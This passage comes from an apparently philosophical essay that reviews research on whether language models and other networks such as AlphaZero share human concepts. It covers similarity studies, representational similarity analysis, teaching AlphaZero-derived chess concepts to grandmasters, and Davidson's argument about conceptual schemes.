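Both models are now several generations old. A more recent one, GPT-4o, was tested in the same way on samples of materials instead of objects. According to *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, its choices matched people's 47% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. No model could match people every time, because people disagree with each other. For the photographs of objects, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the highest achievable accuracy at about 67%, and the limit for materials may be different.

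### Asking a model and measuring its vectors

Researchers can ask a model which objects are similar, or they can calculate similarities from its internal vectors. Du and colleagues used both methods on two models whose vectors are public, with 48 objects. Each number in the table is a correlation between two sets of similarities.

| | Qwen2-VL (text and images) | Llama 3.1 (text only) |
|---|---|---|
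| People and the model's answers | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| People and the model's vectors | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| The model's answers and its own vectors | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Qwen2-VL's answers were closer to people's judgements than to its own vectors. The vectors came from the part of the model that processes images, so the rest of the model may have added much of what made its answers human-like. Whatever the reason, a finding about a model's vectors may not hold for its answers.

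In one of the more pessimistic studies, *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people judged 1,049 items in 34 categories. They first used an algorithm to sort each model's word vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. In each model's best layer, the groups matched people's categories with a score of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, a small model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

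People consider robins more typical birds than penguins, so Shani and colleagues then tested whether the vector for "robin" was closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" was. For most models, the correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. Shani and colleagues conclude that models learn the boundaries of human categories but miss the finer structure inside them.

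That conclusion would be more convincing if they had also asked the models which birds are typical. The cosine between two word vectors may be a poor measure of typicality, since these vectors also carry information about grammar and much else. The result also depends on which layer is used, because layers that were better at separating categories were generally worse at typicality.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more efficiently than people do. Their score adds up how much a set of categories reveals about individual items and how widely the items in each category are spread. The models' groups score better than people's categories. But the sorting algorithm forms groups that keep the spread small, whereas people's categories developed for other purposes, so the comparison seems biased towards the models.

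### From a description to a concept

An ambiguous word such as "bat" doesn't identify a single concept, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used descriptions in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave Llama 3 70B, a model trained only to predict text, examples of descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description to complete with a word. For "Earth's natural satellite", the right word would be "moon". The model produced exactly the intended word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24.

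Xu and colleagues then took the vectors that the model formed from the descriptions and used them to predict people's judgements. With enough examples, they found:

- a correlation of 0.776 with people's ratings of how similar two words are in meaning, compared with 0.464 for an older type of word vector;
- 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices predicted correctly, where chance is 33.3% and disagreement among people sets a limit of 67.7%;
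- a median correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings of features, such as how fast or large various animals are, across 52 combinations of a category and a feature.

The odd-one-out score is a little over halfway between chance and the limit. The vectors did worst where people had judged by colour or texture, much as ChatGPT did in Du and colleagues' study. Xu and colleagues point out that people blind from birth also differ from sighted people in what they know about colour, though we don't usually conclude that they lack the concept RED.

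These results look much better than the weak correlations for typicality, even though both studies measured vectors rather than the models' own ratings. But Xu and colleagues used vectors formed from whole descriptions, after giving the model examples of the task, while Shani and colleagues used vectors for single words. Typicality is also a vaguer quality than speed or size. The studies therefore don't contradict each other, but neither gives a single overall measure of how closely models and people agree.

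### Matching arrangements of different features

Neuroscientists use the method that Laakso and Cottrell applied to networks, correlating one system's list of distances with another's, and call it representational similarity analysis. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows that two systems can get a high score even when they respond to entirely different features of what they see.

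Suppose one system represents only how shiny things are and another represents only their shape. If the test consists of balloons, light bulbs and dogs, both will put balloons close to light bulbs and far from dogs. The two systems' distances will match because, in this set, the shiny things are also the round ones. Adding a matt ball and a shiny box to the test would show the difference between the systems.

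They demonstrated the same effect in real networks:

1. They trained an image network to sort photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships, and measured the distances between the categories in its activations.
2. They added a single coloured pixel to every photograph, in a position that depended on the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them closely matched the distances in the first network.
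3. They trained another network on the altered photographs. It learned to rely on the pixel, so it was almost always right when the pixel was there and close to chance when it wasn't. The first network ignored the pixel.
4. They showed both networks photographs with the pixel and compared their distances.

The score was about as high as for two networks with ordinary training. It was much lower when the positions of the pixels didn't match the first network's distances, even though the networks that relied on those pixels sorted the photographs equally well.

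Dujmović and colleagues also tested this with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques looking at pictures in eight categories. They marked each category in the network's pictures with a small white patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied on the patches matched the macaques' brain activity as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did, although the macaques had seen the pictures without patches.

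Real photographs don't contain pixels that someone has placed so carefully, so they ran another experiment in which they ignored the brain recordings and only kept the pixels for related categories close together. Pixels for living things were near each other, and so were pixels for faces. The network again matched human brain activity as well as a normally trained network did, while placing the pixels at random gave a lower score. In most collections of pictures, related things resemble each other in colour, texture and shape, so any of these features could produce a match with the brain.

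Dujmović and colleagues claim only that a high score can't rule this out, not that it explains earlier matches between networks and brains. Whether the distances match also depends on the choice of pictures. The network that relied on pixels matched the normal one on photographs with the pixel but not on photographs without it. A holist might answer that representations with matching distances are the same by definition, but would then have to say that the two networks share representations only while they are being tested on photographs with the pixel.

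However, relying on different features doesn't by itself mean having different concepts. Someone who identifies gold by its colour can share the concept GOLD with people who test it, since he would change his mind if a test showed he was wrong. But the network that relied on the pixel had no way to learn that a ship without the pixel is still a ship.

### More direct tests

Better tests use new cases that have some of a concept's usual features but lack others. Dujmović and colleagues recommend pictures for which rival models make opposite predictions. To compare a model with people, one could use a robot that looks exactly like a dog, or a shaved and painted dog. If a model and a person agree about dogs only when the examples are ordinary, their agreement is weak evidence that they share the concept.

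Borderline cases may have no right answer. *Avoiding Conflict* explains that the philosopher Diego Marconi expected speakers to have much the same command of a simple word like "spoon". But in 1973 the linguist William Labov found that people drew the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths, and disagreed most about unusual shapes. A model that shares our concept of a cup should therefore be confident only where people agree.

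Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, studied hate speech, a contested category. They divided the average distance between sentences from different groups by the average distance within groups, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. In the language model GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio was 1.41 for sentences on computer science and Shakespeare, but only 1.01 for hateful and other tweets. This could mean that the model lacks the concept, or that its boundary is as blurred as ours. The measure also averages over whole vectors, so it could miss a distinction that depends on a single direction. A more informative test would be whether the model is uncertain about the same tweets that people disagree about.

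Two thinkers can clearly disagree about a particular case and still share a concept, as in the case of Burge's patient, so it helps to look at what else they infer. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compares three ways of finding out how people and a language model organise things: lists of features, odd-one-out choices and ratings of pairs. People's results were highly consistent across the three tasks. The model often did well on individual tasks. For example, the distances from its feature lists captured 89% of the variation in the distances from people's lists. But its results on different tasks fitted together less well than people's did. The model is old, but the test is still useful, because a system's answers about dogs should fit together if one concept of a dog is behind them all.

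To test how their model handles a conflict, Xu and colleagues paired a description with a wrong label, such as a random string of letters, and then asked for the word that fits the same description. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other things, it increasingly gave the right word. The correct examples also made it clearer that the task was to supply ordinary English words. That may be enough to explain the change, without supposing that the model noticed the wrong label as a person might.

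The most direct way to find out what a network's internal state does is to alter it, as researchers did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the Othello board. This would help interpret the similarity results, because a correlation can't show that a model uses the vectors in question. Xu and colleagues say that models may not rely on the vectors in their study when writing ordinary text. If a state is the model's concept of a dog, suppressing it should affect how the model labels pictures of dogs, what it infers about barking and how it answers questions about leashes, but not its answers about ships. The same method would distinguish Dujmović and colleagues' networks, because suppressing whatever tracks the pixel would ruin one network's performance without affecting the other's.

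Nobody can do quite this to a person, but one can tell people and models the same new fact, such as that an animal they had taken for a fish breathes air, and see whether they revise the same beliefs. Similar revisions would be better evidence of a shared concept than similar distances, because they show how each thinker would correct a mistake. They would still not be conclusive for a social externalist, who would also need to know which community each thinker's words came from.

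## Concepts found first in a machine

The comparisons so far have been searches for human concepts in networks. But a network could have a concept that no person has. Such a concept would be like the new kind of number whose inventor died before telling anybody, except that people might still learn it by studying the network.

A feature that researchers can't name may already be familiar to people. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, which has no single-word equivalent in English. English speakers can still recognise a warm, sociable evening and explain what makes it so, which means they have something close to the concept.

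In other cases, people may lack a concept but be able to learn it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move may have been based on a general idea that no player had thought of. Some concepts could be impossible for people to learn, perhaps because applying them means weighing thousands of details at once. Even these wouldn't be private like Dr Lauben's way of thinking of himself, since another network could have them. It would be hard to show that people can't learn a particular concept, because someone who fails might succeed with more time or a better teacher.

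### Candidate concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look, because people have recorded their games for centuries and computers now play better than any person. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure that explores where the moves lead. It learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many strong correspondences between the network's representations and human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have.

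They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they assume that a vector in AlphaZero's network can represent it. They found candidates in three steps:

1. They picked positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, preferred different moves.
2. For each position, they recorded the line of play that the search preferred and several lines that it rated lower.
3. They looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which v · z was higher at each step of the preferred line than at the same step of the others. Here z is the list of activations in one layer.

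To get v · z, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose the activations z are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 5, 3) in another. If v is (1, 0, 0), v · z is 2 for the preferred line and 1 for the other, so v may track something that the preferred line increases. For lines that work by preventing something, Schut and colleagues reversed the comparison.

Many such vectors represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each vector, they collected positions that exemplified it, and the student had to choose the same move as the full program in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

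The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's activations during its own games with its activations when it processed grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if they could consistently reconstruct it better from the activations in AlphaZero's own games, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both filters. But the novelty filter only compares games, so a vector could pass it even if it represented something that grandmasters understand but seldom get to use.

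Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations, though human concepts could become harder to detect without other concepts replacing them.

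### Teaching grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

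In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes a pawn move, and then retreats to the same square. The pawn move weakens the black king just enough that White can later trade the queen for a knight and a bishop, which chess teachers normally warn against.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
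|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because these counts imply a standard error across concepts of at least about 0.3. The gain probably wasn't just luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests, and it comes from only four people.

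The players may also have improved without learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues mention that some puzzles may have been harder than others, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for strange moves, though they think priming is less likely in players who look for such moves all the time. Practice with the puzzles could also have helped. To separate these explanations, the experiment would have needed a group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions before taking the same final test. The computer student was tested with a comparison of this kind, and it learned more from positions chosen for a concept than from random ones. But the concept positions also improved its choices in random positions, so some of what it learned was general, and the same may be true of the grandmasters.

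Better pattern recognition is a less clear-cut rival explanation, because recognising when a plan applies may be a large part of having a chess concept. But four examples fit many different rules, just as pointing to a red pencil and saying "tove" leaves open what the word means. So a player could learn one rule while AlphaZero followed another, and both could choose the same moves in the test. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what their two sample puzzles for one concept have in common. They also suggest that AlphaZero often combines known ideas in unusual ways and gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces. If so, the grandmasters may have changed their conception of a good sacrifice without gaining a new concept.

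### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without words for what they were learning. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for machine concepts, so that people can refer to them and combine them with the rest of language. They also think a new label guards against wishful interpretation, because researchers who call a feature "good_m" instead of "good" are less likely to assume that it matches what people mean by "good".

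One objection is that people could describe any concept in existing words if they used enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues reply that without the word "house", language would be hopelessly clumsy, because we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that machines have concepts our existing words can't express.

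Their method teaches a new word to a language model:

1. Add the word to the model's vocabulary, with a starting vector such as that of an unrelated word.
2. Collect prompts that contain the word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each with an answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
3. Adjust the word's vector until the model favours the answers that show the concept. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves as before whenever the word is absent.

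In later work, the main quantity that training reduces is

−log σ(βΔ), with Δ = log [p(c)/p(r)] − log [p₀(c)/p₀(r)].

Here p(c) and p(r) are the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers, p₀ stands for the same probabilities before training, β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The quantity is about 0.69 when Δ is 0 and shrinks towards 0 as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

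Two of the three words in the original experiments stood for human ideas, length and variety. To train the third, "good_m", the researchers had Google's model Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then used the best and worst of them. When they asked for "extremely good_m" answers, Gemma gave the results an average score of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_m" ones. They didn't compare "good_m" with plain "good", so it's hard to tell whether it captured anything that the English word doesn't.

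In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, the words moved a small Gemma model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. The model could also describe some of the words, although it had never seen them defined. When the researchers replaced each word with a summary of these descriptions, the model still moved 83% of the way.

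The model gave "lack" as one synonym for the word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened a Gemini model's answers. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, though a person might also guess that a lack answer should leave things out.

People had chosen nearly all these concepts. The closest to a machine concept was that of an answer to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Prompts containing the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts containing five examples instead. Anyone who knows the definition can talk about such answers and rely on Gemini to identify them, much as Burge's patient relied on his doctor to determine what counts as arthritis. But the researchers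 didn't test whether people could learn to recognise them.

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compares trained words with ordinary instructions. For short answers, the trained word closed 95.5% of the gap and an instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the trained word closed 69.2% and an instruction 85.7%. So a new word has little advantage where people can already say what they want. When asked to explain the word for child-friendly answers, the model also made up words, such as "Poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the trained word, which seems more likely than that they named a new concept.

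### Is a reusable feature enough?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify in different contexts. Under this definition, people needn't be able to describe a concept. That seems right, since a dog's concept of some smell, if it has one, doesn't depend on our having words for it.

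But the definition also includes things that few philosophers would call concepts. When a thermostat's sensor registers cold, its state carries the same information in any room, yet thermostats fail every test for having concepts. Barez and colleagues could answer that they are defining a unit of information, not what it takes to think with one. If so, finding a machine-specific concept in their sense doesn't show that the network has a concept in the sense of a constituent of thoughts.

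It can also be unclear how many concepts a neuron responds to. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several concepts that people see as unrelated. But such a neuron might be responding to one kind of thing that people have no concept for. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the rest of the network treats these seemingly unrelated cases alike.

Schut and colleagues add the requirement that a concept help another agent solve a task. In *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, Hu (2025) requires that each concept be recoverable from the others, so that K(xᵢ | the other concepts) ≈ 0, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces xᵢ from them. The bits 1, 0 and 1 meet this condition, because each is 1 exactly when the other two differ. Any piece of data also meets it when paired with a copy of itself, so Hu favours ways of dividing up experience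 with little repetition. Hu's standard for dividing up information is stricter, but it doesn't require an agent that can reason with a concept or notice when it has misapplied one.

AlphaZero does something a little like correcting mistakes, because its search can override the network's first choice of move. Whether it uses the vectors that Schut and colleagues found is less clear. The student's progress shows that the positions picked out by a vector have something useful in common, not that AlphaZero's own choices depend on the vector. If suppressing the vector stopped AlphaZero from finding these plans but left the rest of its play intact, the case that it has a concept would be much stronger. That evidence still wouldn't satisfy Davidson, who thought that only creatures with language have concepts.

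### Davidson on conceptual schemes

Davidson also doubted that any thinker could have a system of concepts wholly different from ours. His argument in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) runs roughly as follows:

1. A thinker has a wholly different conceptual scheme only if we can't translate its language into ours.
2. A scheme must either organise the world or experience, or fit it.
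3. Organising something means arranging the things in it, as one organises a wardrobe by arranging the clothes. A language that did this would have words for things much like those we talk about, so we could translate a good deal of it.
4. For a scheme to fit all the evidence is just for it to be true. A different scheme would therefore be a language that was largely true but untranslatable.
5. We have no grasp of what truth in a language is apart from translation.
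6. So we can't make sense of a wholly different scheme.

The fifth premise relies on the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for German has to imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and a theory that does this for every German sentence translates German into the language of the theory. Thomas Nagel objected that people who never developed beyond the mental age of nine could not understand some truths that others know, and that cleverer beings might likewise know truths that we could not understand. This seems a good reason to doubt that only what we can translate can be true.

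*On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* (Denson, 2025) applies Davidson's argument to language models. M. Beatrice Fazi had argued that a model builds a self-enclosed world because it has no access to the world outside. Denson doubts that the contrast between these two worlds makes sense, and suggests that a model's words may be about the same world as ours, even if they refer to it imperfectly.

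Even if Davidson's argument is sound, it rules out only a *complete* failure of translation. He treated partial failure separately. Suppose a friend calls a passing ketch a yawl, a similar boat with its rear mast further back. He may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" differently. To interpret him at all, we have to assume that most of his beliefs are true, and Davidson thought this often leaves no sharp line between a difference in concepts and a difference in belief. That makes it harder to say whether the grandmasters gained new concepts or new beliefs about old ones, but it doesn't imply that they had nothing to learn.

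The argument also doesn't imply that translation is quick, or possible without new words. No one could have translated a lecture on quarks into the English of 1900 without first teaching the audience some physics. Hu points out that a few examples are usually enough to teach someone what an avocado is, while explaining horses to people who have never seen one takes far more. The grandmasters could learn from a handful of puzzles because they and AlphaZero play on the same board, by the same rules and with the same aim.

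We might therefore be unable to grasp a particular machine concept even if we understood most of what surrounded it. We could see that a program won by using some feature, and predict roughly when that feature would matter, without ever learning to apply it ourselves. But if we couldn't connect anything in a network with something we understood, we would have no reason to think the network contained concepts at all.
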